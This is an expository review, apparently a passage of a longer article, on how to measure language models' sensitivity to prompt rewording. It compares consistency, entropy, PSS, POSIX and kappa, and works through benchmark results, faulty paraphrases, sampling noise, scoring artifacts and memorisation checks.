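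Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, chose entropy. They average the model's predictions over many paraphrases of the task description, which gives a distribution $p_\tau(y|x)$ over the $C$ possible classes for each text $x$. Sensitivity is the entropy of that distribution divided by its maximum:

$$S_\tau(x) = -\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_{y} p_\tau(y|x)\ln p_\tau(y|x)$$

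The five example answers score 0.36 on this scale, where 0 is perfectly stable.

Confusingly, Errica and colleagues also define a "consistency" that has little to do with SCORE's. It compares two *different* texts $x$ and $x'$ that belong to the same class:

$$C_y(x,x') = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left|p_\tau(c|x) - p_\tau(c|x')\right|$$

Suppose the second text gets B in two wordings and C in three. The two distributions are 0.8/0.2 and 0.4/0.6, and their consistency is 0.6. This comparison is useful when the classes are meaningful, such as questions about a person and questions about a place. It makes no sense on MMLU, where the items with correct answer B share only that letter.

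### Comparing correctness or probabilities

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, compare whether the answers are right instead of comparing the answers. If $Y(p)$ is 1 when the model is correct under prompt $p$ and 0 when it isn't, the score of one item with a set of prompts $P$ is

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |Y(p_i) - Y(p_j)|}{\binom{|P|}{2}}$$

and PromptSensiScore, or PSS, is the average of $S$ over the dataset. For B, B, B, C, B the result depends on the answer key. If B or C is correct, four of the ten pairs differ and $S$ is 0.4. If A or D is correct, all five answers are wrong and $S$ is 0, although the model changed its mind. For right-or-wrong items, $S$ is simply $2m/(m-1)$ times the variance across wordings that Romanou and colleagues call brittleness before they divide by the total, so it shares the blind spot of their grid.

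PSS also depends on accuracy. With twelve prompts, a model that is right 95% of the time cannot have a PSS above about 0.104, however erratic the rest of its answers are. Zhuo and colleagues generally treat anything below 0.1 as high robustness, so a very accurate model will almost always count as highly robust, as will one that is nearly always wrong.

POSIX works on probabilities. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, take the response $y_j$ that a model gave to wording $x_j$ and compute how likely the same response would have been under each other wording $x_i$. With $N$ wordings and $L_j$ tokens in the response $y_j$,

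$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\frac{\left|\ln P(y_j|x_i) - \ln P(y_j|x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

POSIX is the average of $\psi$ over all items. Say a model answers B to both of two wordings, with probability 0.9 the first time and 0.5 the second. Every measure based on counting would show perfect stability, but $\psi$ is $\ln(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.59. This makes $\psi$ useful as an early warning, because at 0.5 another small change could produce a different answer.

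| Measure | Correct labels? | Token probabilities? | Free text? | Value for B, B, B, C, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority share | no | no | only if answers can be matched | 0.8 |
| Consistency rate (SCORE) | no | no | only if answers can be matched | 0.6 |
| Sensitivity (Errica and colleagues) | no | no | no | 0.36 |
| Consistency (Errica and colleagues) | yes | no | no | needs a second item |
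| PSS (ProSA) | yes, or quality scores | no | yes, with a judge | 0.4 or 0 |
| POSIX | no | yes | yes | needs probabilities |

PSS and POSIX, the "free text" measures in the last two rows, have limitations. PSS needs another model to score each reply between 0 and 1, and it counts two quite different replies of equal quality as no change. POSIX needs no judge, but it compares exact strings, so a model that says the same thing in different words can look sensitive, as Chatterjee and colleagues acknowledge. The computation POSIX requires also grows with the square of the number of wordings, and evaluators can't run it on a commercial model whose provider won't reveal the probability of a given reply.

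### Agreement by chance

A model that guesses independently each time will match itself on half of all pairs when the options are yes and no, and on a quarter when there are four options. Pairwise agreement of 0.6 is therefore poor on BoolQ and considerably better on MMLU. One simple correction subtracts the chance level and divides by what remains. With $k$ options,

$$\frac{P - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

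which gives 0.20 for the BoolQ figure and 0.47 for the MMLU one. Without some such step, nobody should compare raw agreement between the two benchmarks.

The chance level of majority share also depends on the number of wordings. Blind guessing among four options gives an expected majority share of 0.50 with five wordings and 0.42 with ten. Expected pairwise agreement is 0.25 in both cases, which is a good reason to prefer that measure.

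Real models don't guess evenly, though. One may lean towards "yes" or towards the letter A, and two answers drawn from a lopsided habit will match more often. Fleiss' kappa, a statistic that researchers originally used to compare human raters, takes this into account. Each wording plays the role of a rater, much as *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) does with the varied conditions under which one audio model answers A–D items. If $p_j$ is the share of option $j$ among all the model's answers, over all items and wordings, and $\bar P$ is the average pairwise agreement, then

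$$P_e = \sum_j p_j^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance can make a large difference. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) reports 81% pairwise agreement over five paraphrases of moral dilemmas, but an average kappa of 0.56, often classed as "moderate".

Kappa has a well-known weakness when one answer dominates. Suppose two models each give the same answer to both wordings on 90% of BoolQ pairs. The first answers "yes" 62% of the time, the same rate as the answer key, and has a kappa of 0.79. The second answers "yes" 95% of the time and has a kappa of −0.05. *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) calls this the "high agreement, low reliability" paradox, and *Flip-Flop Consistency* drops kappa because of it. Dropping kappa seems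 too hasty for rewordings. A biased coin that lands on "yes" 95% of the time would match itself on 90.5% of pairs, so the second model's agreement is no better than chance, and its kappa correctly reflects that. But a user of this model would still nearly always get the same answer twice, which kappa doesn't show, so an evaluator should report both raw agreement and kappa.

### Always A, always wrong, and unsure

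A program that always prints "A" has a majority share and a consistency rate of 1. Its sensitivity and PSS are 0, and so is its POSIX score if it gives "A" the same probability every time. It also gets a perfect score on the second measure of Errica and colleagues, because all texts of a class get the same distribution. Kappa is undefined because $\bar P$ and $P_e$ both equal 1, so the formula divides zero by zero. *Flip-Flop Consistency* therefore reports F1, a measure of correctness, next to agreement. Another remedy, for multiple-choice items, is to rotate the options so that each of the four appears first once, and to compare the *content* the program picked instead of the letter. The program's pairwise agreement then drops from 1 to 0.

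Errica and colleagues also discuss the opposite extreme, a predictor that answers at random. Its sensitivity is near 1, but in theory so is its consistency, because its answers have the same distribution for every text in a class. Neither score is therefore safe to interpret alone. With the 30 paraphrases they used, the measured consistency is lower than in theory because random answers don't spread out quite evenly.

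A model that gives the same wrong answer every time still meets the definition of agreement. Nalbandyan and colleagues write that of two models with similar accuracy, the one that repeats its errors is "arguably preferable". Chatterjee and colleagues also deliberately count such a model as insensitive to rewording. This is sensible for a programmer, because an error that recurs in every wording is easier to find and correct than one that appears only in some.

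A model may also answer "I'm not sure." If it does so in all five wordings, it is fair to count that as full agreement. Mixed replies such as B, B, B, unsure, unsure are harder to score. Pairwise agreement is 0.4 if "unsure" counts as a separate answer, and 1 if the evaluator discards those two replies as invalid. Both scores are misleading, because B and "unsure" don't contradict each other as B and C do. The best solution is probably to report both how often the model gives a definite answer and how well those answers match. Most benchmarks avoid the issue by forcing a choice, but then a model can express uncertainty only by changing its answer.

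### Should a model repeat its mistakes?

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2024) argue in *How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* that a model should be consistent when it is right and inconsistent when it is wrong, so more consistency is not always better. They reason that a model puts most of the probability on one answer when it has learned a fact and spreads it over many when it hasn't. Its answers should therefore vary when it doesn't know the fact, and a model that repeats the same wrong answer gives users false confidence in that answer.

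Zheng and colleagues test consistency by varying the answer options rather than rewording the question. The model first answers an open question, and another model, GPT-3.5, generates plausible alternatives. The evaluators then build 20 multiple-choice versions of the question, each with the model's own answer, three random alternatives and an "unsure" option. The consistency score is the share of the 20 in which the model picks its original answer. They ran the test on 26 models with 3,000 questions from Wikipedia-based datasets, which were almost certainly in the models' training data, and 3,000 unanswerable questions, such as ones about invented people or the supreme leader of a country in 2040.

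Models were generally more consistent on their right answers than on their wrong ones, as expected from the argument. But models that were more consistent on right answers also tended to be more consistent on wrong ones. Across the 26 models, the correlation between the two consistency scores was 0.81 without worked examples, 0.78 with four, and 0.51 when two of the four examples showed the model responding that it was unsure. Both scores rose with model size, while fine-tuning made no notable difference to either.

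Matching answers to two wordings are evidence that the answer is right only if the model repeats right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and rewording a question gets the same answer 95% of the time when the first answer was right and 50% of the time when it was wrong. The probability that the first answer is right is then 88% if the second matches it and only 29% if it doesn't. If the model also repeated wrong answers 95% of the time, the probability would be 80% whether or not the answers matched.

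The proposal describes a useful symptom but is much less convincing as a goal for developers. A model that can detect that it doesn't know should say so, and Zheng and colleagues reward that on their unanswerable questions. Random wrong answers help only users who ask more than once, while everyone else still gets an error. Not all wrong answers come from ignorance, either. A popular misconception may appear thousands of times in a model's training data, and the model may then repeat it consistently, with its probability concentrated on one answer. Sometimes the answer key is wrong, as with the BoolQ items that Clark and colleagues found to be mislabelled, and the model that is consistently marked wrong is the one to trust.

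The disagreement with Nalbandyan and colleagues is mostly about how the model is used. Repeatable errors are preferable in a program that calls a model once per document, but dangerous for someone who rephrases a medical question to check the reply. Measuring agreement separately on right and wrong answers serves both uses and requires nothing extra where labels exist.

### Agreement on real benchmarks

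For SCORE, Nalbandyan and colleagues ran nine open models with ten prompts each on three datasets. The datasets were MMLU-Pro; 2,340 items with up to five options from AGIEval, a collection of standardised exams such as the SAT and LSAT; and 5,000 competition problems from MATH, where the model writes its own answer. The prompts varied the instruction and the position of the question. The models responded in free text, and a script extracted the final answer. Each cell in the table shows mean accuracy followed by the consistency rate, both in percent.

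| Model | AGIEval | MMLU-Pro | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 405B | 77.0 / 86.1 | 72.8 / 79.8 | 71.0 / 69.8 |
| Mistral Large 123B | 68.8 / 74.3 | 63.6 / 70.2 | 70.9 / 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 72.0 / 80.5 | 65.7 / 72.0 | 66.3 / 64.6 |
| Llama-3 70B | 69.2 / 80.5 | 59.1 / 70.8 | 51.8 / 50.1 |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 63.6 / 66.4 | 49.4 / 53.3 | 53.3 / 48.0 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 52.4 / 58.9 | 41.0 / 46.7 | 40.7 / 36.9 |
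| Llama-3.1 8B | 53.9 / 59.7 | 44.4 / 47.9 | 50.2 / 46.0 |
| Qwen-2 7B | 52.4 / 61.5 | 41.3 / 49.1 | 57.6 / 58.3 |

(The ninth model, Qwen-2 72B, is missing because its published mean on MATH lies above its published maximum.)

Yi-1.5 34B is the clearest example of how accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change. Its MATH accuracy stayed between 52.7% and 54.7% across all ten prompts, a spread of two points, so its relative accuracy would be close to 1. Yet more than half of all pairs of answers to the same question differed.

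The two 70B Llama models have the same consistency rate on AGIEval, although the newer one is more accurate. Two answers to an item can match because both are right or because both make the same mistake, and the share of pairs where both are right can't exceed the mean accuracy. For Llama-3 70B, at least 11 of every 100 pairs are therefore repeated mistakes (a consistency rate of 80.5 minus a mean accuracy of 69.2), compared with at least 8 or 9 for Llama-3.1 70B. A more exact split can't be calculated from the published averages.

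Every model's answers are more consistent on AGIEval than on MMLU-Pro. Nalbandyan and colleagues suggest that MMLU-Pro's harder questions and larger number of options might explain the gap. The number of options explains part of it. If we assume that every AGIEval item has five options and every MMLU-Pro item has ten, the simple chance correction shrinks the gap for Llama-3.1 8B from about 12 points to 7 or 8. Answers on MATH hardly ever match by chance, so its low consistency rates look worse than they are when compared with rates on the two multiple-choice benchmarks.

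One of the ten prompts, which told models to reply with a single letter only, lowered the accuracy of all nine models on both multiple-choice datasets. Nalbandyan and colleagues call this curious and leave the prompt out of their further analysis, though the lowest accuracies in their per-model results seem to include it. Accuracy likely fell because the prompt discouraged the models from reasoning in writing first, while several others told them to think step by step. This difference is more than a rewording because it changes how much reasoning a model may do before answering, and it probably causes some of the disagreement in the table. Randomness in generation may also contribute, and the consistency rate can't separate it from the effect of the prompt.

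Instability can also come from a vague instruction. Errica and colleagues had Llama 3 sort questions by the kind of answer they call for, using 30 paraphrases of the task. The question "When did the Hindenberg crash?" had a sensitivity of 0.67, and the model put it in the correct class, Number, only 17 times out of 30. The ten most sensitive questions were all about dates, and the prompt did not include the rule that dates count as numbers. Adding that rule reduced sensitivity for the Hindenburg question to 0.08, and the model classified it correctly 29 times. Sensitivity for a question about Kennedy's election fell only from 0.61 to 0.54. Finding these questions required no labels, which is an advantage of agreement measures over accuracy.

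Chatterjee and colleagues tested eight open models of seven or eight billion parameters with 20 misspelt versions, 20 templates and 20 paraphrases per item. For the base version of Llama-3-8B on MMLU, POSIX was 0.09 for misspellings, 0.11 for paraphrases and 1.11 for templates. A value of 1.11 means that switching templates typically changed the probability of a response by a factor of three per token. On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, paraphrases had the largest effect for nearly all models. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut the paraphrase score of Llama-2-7B on MMLU from 0.16 to 0.035, and further examples made little difference. The template figures may overstate inconsistency, because each MMLU response was five tokens long and a template that leads a model to write "(B)" instead of "B." can raise POSIX without changing the option chosen.

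### Confidence and stability

For ProSA, Zhuo and colleagues wrote twelve prompts per dataset in four styles, such as giving the model a role or adding an emotional appeal. They ran eight open models on CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge, five options), ARC-Challenge (school science), MATH and HumanEval (programming). Llama3-70B-Instruct was the most stable on average, but size predicted stability poorly, and the three Qwen1.5 models from 7 to 72 billion parameters were about equally sensitive. On HumanEval, GPT-4o solved more problems than Llama3-70B-Instruct (79.8% versus 70.8%) but was more sensitive to the prompt, with a sensitivity score (PSS) of 0.15 versus 0.07.

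They then looked for an explanation in the model's confidence, measured as the probability of its most likely next token, averaged over the twelve prompts. They grouped CommonsenseQA items by PSS. With twelve prompts, an item's PSS can take only seven values (0, 0.17, 0.30 and so on up to 0.55), so their four groups correspond to how many of the twelve answers differed from the majority, by being right when most were wrong or wrong when most were right.

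| Answers out of line | Mistral-7B | InternLM2-7B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.60 |
| 2 or 3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| 4 to 6 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.53 |

In the data from Zhuo and colleagues, models are clearly more confident on items whose correctness never changes, but among items that do change, confidence is a poor guide to how often. InternLM2-7B's confidence even rises slightly among the items that change most often, and Mistral-7B's is still 0.78 on items it gets right about half the time. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that sensitivity to the prompt is essentially a reflection of confidence. Arithmetic alone would also produce some link. If option B has a probability of 0.88 and C has 0.05, a rewording has to shift a lot of probability to change the answer, but if they have 0.40 and 0.38, a small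 shift is enough.

For free text, GPT-4 scored replies to an original prompt and two rewritten versions. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the score of a reply changed by 0.25 to 0.27 on average between versions, nearly as much as the 0.275 change from replacing Llama3-70B with the much weaker Llama3-8B. Part of the change between versions must come from GPT-4's own inconsistency as a judge.

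### Facts and opinions

Because agreement needs no answer key, researchers can also measure it on questions of opinion. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, July 2026) compares agreement on factual questions from MMLU, ARC and CulturalBench with agreement on belief-style questions from the Political Compass Test, ValueBench and the World Values Survey. The researchers tested models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families at temperature 0 with seven kinds of prompt change and computed the majority share for each item.

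| Change | Belief-style | Factual | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option order | 0.328 | 0.485 | 15.7 |
| Format | 0.743 | 0.873 | 13.0 |
| Option labels | 0.771 | 0.827 | 5.7 |
| Paraphrase | 0.888 | 0.938 | 5.0 |
| Spelling | 0.917 | 0.938 | 2.1 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.928 | 0.943 | 1.5 |
| Synonyms | 0.933 | 0.938 | 0.5 |

The overall averages are 0.849 for factual questions and 0.787 for belief-style questions, and the difference is highly significant in a regression that accounts for repeated answers to the same item. Most of this difference comes from changes in how the answers are presented. For the four wording changes (the last four rows), the averages are 0.939 and 0.917, a gap of about two points.

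The figures for option order look doubtful. Random guessing among four options would give a majority share of about 0.42 over ten orderings, so 0.328 is lower than even guessing should produce. Kamal and colleagues explain how they converted substitute labels back to letters, but for reordered options they mention only that they tracked the correct answer where one exists. If they compared letters rather than the options themselves, a model that chose the same option in all four rotations would score 0.25 despite being perfectly stable. In SCORE, where the consistency rate also covers reordered options, all nine models were more consistent across orderings than across prompts on both multiple-choice datasets. Excluding the option-order row narrows the overall gap between factual and belief-style questions from 0.062 to 0.046.

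Majority share also doesn't measure how far apart the answers are. On a survey scale, moving from "agree" to "strongly agree" counts as much as moving to "strongly disagree". A measure weighted by distance would show whether models switch between neighbouring answers or reverse their position, which matters a good deal to anyone who wants to infer beliefs from the replies.

A model that answers consistently across paraphrases may still disagree with other models. In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) gave five models 200 opinion questions, each with five human-checked paraphrases, and allowed only "Yes", "No" or "Neither" as answers. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 3 70B were more sensitive to phrasing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was highly consistent across paraphrases but disagreed with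 the other models more often. Alhetelah and Ahmad attribute stability more to alignment and reasoning design than to size, but this is hard to establish from five models that differ in all three.

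## Whether the wording is what changed the answer

If a model answers B to a question and C to a rewording of it, the model may be sensitive to wording, but there are four other possible causes that an evaluator can check for. The rewording may have changed the meaning. The model may be answering partly at random, so that it would have switched on an identical prompt too. The scoring script may have misread one of the replies. The model may also have memorised the published question.

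### Rewordings that change the question

Changing a single word can change a question's correct answer. For example, an astronaut who flies to the Moon keeps the same mass but not the same weight, so swapping the two terms can matter. In *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) reworded MMLU to look for memorised questions, and they listed this swap as an error in their instructions to the model that checked the rewordings. They also print six questions that Qwen3-14B answered correctly in the original wording and wrongly in the new one. They attribute these failures to overfitting, but at least three of the rewordings change the question's meaning.

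| Original question | Reworded question | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Which option is not a characteristic of bacteria? | Which option "fails to represent a defining trait" of bacteria? | A true characteristic that doesn't define bacteria, such as having a cell wall, is now also a correct answer |
| What verdict is most likely if the state prosecutes a man for murder? | What is "the most probable outcome" if it charges him? | A charge can end in a plea bargain, without a trial |
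| 7 divided by the reciprocal of the larger integer equals 4 | 7 divided by the larger integer equals 4 | The equation |

In the first two cases, a reader can probably still infer the intended question from the unchanged answer options. The third cannot be fixed this way, because neither version as printed has a solution in whole numbers. The larger "integer" would be 4/7 in the original and 7/4 in the rewording.

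These rewordings had passed several checks. Cohen-Inger and colleagues compared embeddings, had OpenAI's o3 model judge every pair, corrected the 1–2% that failed, and checked about a fifth of the MMLU questions by hand. For mathematics, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes another simple check, in which a program compares the numbers in the two versions and triggers a new rewording if they differ. This catches a missing or changed number, but it would not catch the loss of "reciprocal" if 56, 7 and 4 were all still there.

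The validity of model-written paraphrases depends heavily on the type of paraphrase and the model that writes it. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), annotators accepted between 33% and 92% of paraphrases, depending on the type and on whether GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote them. They rejected some that kept the meaning but sounded unnatural, such as one about trying to "pacify" somebody "down".

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, used a more thorough procedure on two factual question sets (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two mathematics sets (GSM8K and MATH-500). GPT-4.1-mini reworded each question, following either a tip such as "reorder the clauses" or a tone such as formal or casual. The researchers discarded rewordings that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the meaning was the same, and a smaller model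 checked that each version implied the other. Checking both directions matters because "the Sharks won a Stanley Cup in 2016" implies "the Sharks won a Stanley Cup", but not the reverse.

Five annotators then looked at about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic checks on 98.0% of the TruthfulQA pairs and 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs. Each GSM8K question had 8.4 rewordings on average. If the other 7.6% of GSM8K pairs are all faulty rewordings that the checks missed, and they are spread randomly across questions, about half of the questions have at least one. That is enough to distort any measure that requires a model to succeed on every wording.

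Some of the GSM8K paraphrases seem to have made the questions faulty. Averaged over all wordings, accuracy fell by 3 to 6 points for each of the 13 models, and GPT-4.1 lost about as much as Qwen3-0.6B (4.3 and 4.4 points). It would be odd for such different models to be equally sensitive to wording, whereas a faulty question causes errors in strong and weak models alike. Under majority voting, where one bad paraphrase has little effect, GPT-4.1 lost only 0.4 points.

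Faghih and colleagues also repeated the GSM8K analysis with a second judge, GPT-5, keeping only rewordings that both judges accepted. Agreement with the annotators rose to about 97.7%. The table gives the share of questions for which the model's original answer differed from its majority answer across wordings.

| Model | One judge | Two judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.0% |
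| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 17.7% | 18.8% |

Accounting for faulty paraphrases removed between a quarter and a half of the apparent sensitivity in the stronger models but hardly changed it in the two weakest. Faulty paraphrases are therefore most misleading when the true failure rate is low, as it is for the models people care about most.

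The evaluator should also choose which rewordings to keep before seeing the tested models' answers, to avoid the temptation to discard only those that produced embarrassing results. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) followed this order for 285 dilemmas, such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolour in from the rain first. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote one paraphrase of each, and the researchers dropped any paraphrase that either of two judges objected to, which left 262. They inspected 50 of these and found no change of meaning. Four models then showed no statistically reliable shift in how often they put the living subject first. This result concerns totals, so individual answers could still have changed.

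### Running the same prompt again

To find out how much of the disagreement is sampling noise, an evaluator can run each wording several times and compare two rates: how often two runs of the *same* wording disagree, and how often runs of *different* wordings do. Suppose a model gives answer $c$ with probability $p_c$ under one wording and $q_c$ under another. Two runs of the first wording disagree with probability $1 - \sum_c p_c^2$, and one run of each wording disagree with probability $1 - \sum_c p_c q_c$. Let $D_{\text{same}}$ be the average of the two same-wording rates. Then

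$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c (p_c - q_c)^2$$

The difference is zero only if the wording has no effect on the probabilities. If a model says "yes" 55% of the time under both wordings, two of its answers will disagree in 49.5% of cases whether or not the wording changes, so the difference is zero. If the second wording lowers "yes" to 25%, which is a large effect, raw disagreement rises only to 52.5%, while the difference rises to 9 percentage points.

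Many researchers set the temperature to 0 instead, which removes most of the randomness but not necessarily all of it. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server that handles several requests together may add them in a different order depending on how many arrive at once. When two tokens have almost equal scores, these tiny differences can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards depends on that token.

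Temperature 0 can also make a small effect look large. If "yes" has a probability of 51% under one wording and 49% under another, the model answers "yes" every time to the first and "no" every time to the second. The wording caused the change, but with probabilities this close, almost any other change would have done the same.

In *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*, Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) ran each wording of their instructions three times on each model, at a temperature of 0.2. They used four wordings, an original and three paraphrases. The instructions asked eight open models of about seven or eight billion parameters to sort 4,000 news items into four categories. The models had to reply in JSON, a format that programs can read, with a label, a short supporting quotation and three key phrases from the text. All figures in the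 table are percentages.

| Model | Same label in three runs of the original | Same label in original and paraphrase | Replies with usable JSON, original | Replies with usable JSON, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 87.8 | 82.7 to 93.9 | 94.7 | 14.8 to 96.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 95.2 | 90.8 to 92.8 | 97.1 | 96.0 to 97.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.7 | 94.1 to 95.4 | 98.6 | 30.9 to 97.9 |
| Falcon3-7B | 93.8 | 95.1 to 95.7 | 96.8 | 95.1 to 98.1 |
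| Hermes-3-8B | 97.2 | 90.1 to 96.0 | 98.4 | 98.5 to 99.2 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 34.0 | 20.4 to 35.4 | 38.2 | 14.1 to 88.6 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 95.8 | 91.0 to 95.4 | 97.3 | 84.7 to 98.1 |
| LFM2-8B | 94.7 | 92.9 to 93.7 | 97.4 | 96.1 to 98.0 |

The first two columns aren't directly comparable, because three runs have to match in the first and only two in the second. If three runs don't all match, at most one of their three pairs matches. For Mistral-7B, the agreement between two runs of the original is therefore between 95.2% and 96.8%, and the paraphrases lowered it by another 2 to 6 points. For Falcon3-7B, the same calculation gives 93.8% to 95.9%, so its labels changed no more between wordings than between runs.

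The noise figure also appears too high. For every model it is slightly below the share of items with usable JSON in all three runs, which suggests that Maiti and Chowdhury counted an item as unstable whenever one run had no usable JSON. But when they compared wordings, they also took labels from broken replies. The wording may therefore explain a little more of the disagreement than the table implies, though still only a few points for most of these models.

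Noise can't explain the drop in usable JSON from Qwen2.5-7B after rewording. The model produced usable JSON in all three runs of the original prompt for 98.4% of the items, but in only about 31% of its replies to the first and third paraphrases.

A change of meaning might explain Qwen's failures, however. The original prompt and the second paraphrase both say that the key phrases must be a *list*, while the first and third paraphrases ask only for three "distinct substrings". Qwen failed on the two prompts without that instruction, and in the failed reply that Maiti and Chowdhury print, it wrote the three phrases one after another without the brackets that make them a list. A good model should still include the brackets, because JSON requires them, and this explanation doesn't fit Llama-3-8B, which failed on the first and second paraphrases but handled the third. Even so, paraphrases that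 are meant to "preserve" the instructions shouldn't omit a relevant one.

### Answers that the scorer misses

About 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's labels stayed the same under two paraphrases, but Maiti and Chowdhury would have recorded most of its answers as lost if they had read labels only from valid JSON. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the published evidence for prompt sensitivity arose this way.

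The researchers tested four open models of seven to nine billion parameters, along with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond), and the other three asked for free-form answers (NarrativeQA, MATH and SimpleQA). GPT-4o wrote twelve templates that varied the instruction, how the options were numbered and how the answer was requested, but not the question. The researchers first scored the results by conventional methods, which meant log-likelihood scoring for the multiple-choice questions. Then they had the models write out their answers and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to judge whether each one matched the reference answer.

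Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the mean was 90% and the standard deviation was about half a point. A score of 25% is no better than guessing, so log-likelihood scoring evidently failed to measure the model's ability under some templates. The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged scores, which is impossible with twelve templates and so small a standard deviation, though 1.7 points would fit.

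Rankings also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates for the same four open models on each multiple-choice benchmark.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The exception is MATH, where the conventional scorer did as well as the judge. That scorer simplifies expressions and checks whether two answers are mathematically equivalent. So the problem is poor scoring, which a careful script can fix. On GPQA, however, the order of the four models still changed a lot when the judge scored the answers.

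The multiple-choice comparison changes how the model answers as well as how the answer is scored. With log-likelihood scoring the model writes nothing, while the judge scores a reply that the model wrote, possibly after some reasoning. The two methods can therefore give different results even if both are accurate. The result is a good reason to distrust log-likelihood scores as a guide to what users see, but it doesn't prove that the earlier studies scored their models' answers incorrectly.

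The human check by Hua and colleagues suggests that prompt templates do affect correctness, although they conclude that the impact is minimal. For each benchmark, annotators graded one model's replies to 50 questions under all twelve templates. Correctness was the same every time for only 73% of the questions overall and 52% for GPQA. It was most stable for SimpleQA, at 88%, but the model there was GPT-4.1-mini, which answered only about 16% of SimpleQA questions correctly in the tests by Faghih and colleagues, so it had few correct answers that a change of template could turn wrong. Better scoring removed the large swings in total accuracy, but correctness still changed at least once for over a quarter of the questions.

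Liu and Meng (2026) describe the same scoring problem in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*. They wrote five variants of each of 150 prompts and ran them on five compact models at temperature 0. When the original prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, the variants often led the models to reply in conversational prose, which an exact-match script then marked wrong. Only about 22% of the replies to such variants contained the correct label as a whole word. The kind of task predicted this switch to prose better than the choice of model did.

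The 22% figure should be read with caution. Liu and Meng write that the other 78% drift out of the set of possible answers, but this does not account for replies that choose the wrong label, and small models surely make some mistakes of that kind. The figure also depends on whether every variant still asked for only a label, since replying in prose is not an error when the prompt no longer forbids it.

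Some evaluators leave out replies their script can't parse. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests how medical image models respond to paraphrased yes/no questions, excluded between 3.2% and 8.7% of replies, mostly refusals, off-topic remarks and hedges such as "possibly". This avoids counting a parsing error as a changed answer. But if a paraphrase turns a firm "yes" into "cannot determine", the exclusion hides a change that a doctor would want to know about.

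A broken format is still a real failure, because a program that passes the model's output to a database or another tool can't use a correct label inside invalid JSON. Maiti and Chowdhury make this point about agents and data extraction, and Liu and Meng want audits to track format alongside accuracy. Tracking both seems right, as long as the two scores stay separate. A developer can often fix a format problem by restricting what the model is allowed to output, but this doesn't help when rewording the prompt changes the answer itself.

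A judge model can also be wrong. Hua and colleagues tried GPT-4o-mini as a second judge on ARC-Challenge, and for most models the results barely changed. But for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the standard deviation across templates was 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own answers and 0.5 points with the GPT judge, so three quarters of the apparent sensitivity depended on the choice of judge. Faghih and colleagues used four judges for their factual questions and accepted a label only if at least three agreed, including both GPT judges. This is safer, although all four judges were also among the models under test.

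### Questions the model has seen before

The last explanation is that the model memorised the original wording. Cohen-Inger and colleagues designed the C-BOD method to detect this. A language model rewords the questions and leaves the answer options unchanged. If significantly more answers change from right to wrong than from wrong to right, C-BOD flags the model as overfitted.

With rewordings by Claude 3.5 Haiku, 27 open models lost an average of 2.15% of their MMLU accuracy, and the loss was significant for 22 of them. With rewordings by DeepSeek, the average was 1.87%, with 20 significant losses. The 2.75% in the paper's abstract covers only the significant losses. Five GPT models lost between 2.4% and 3.5%, and GPT-5-mini, the most accurate, fell from 90.56% to 88.35%. Some rows of the table for the open models are inconsistent. For example, Gemma-4B's two accuracies under Claude's rewordings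 differ by 12 points, but its reported loss of 222 items is only 1.6 points.

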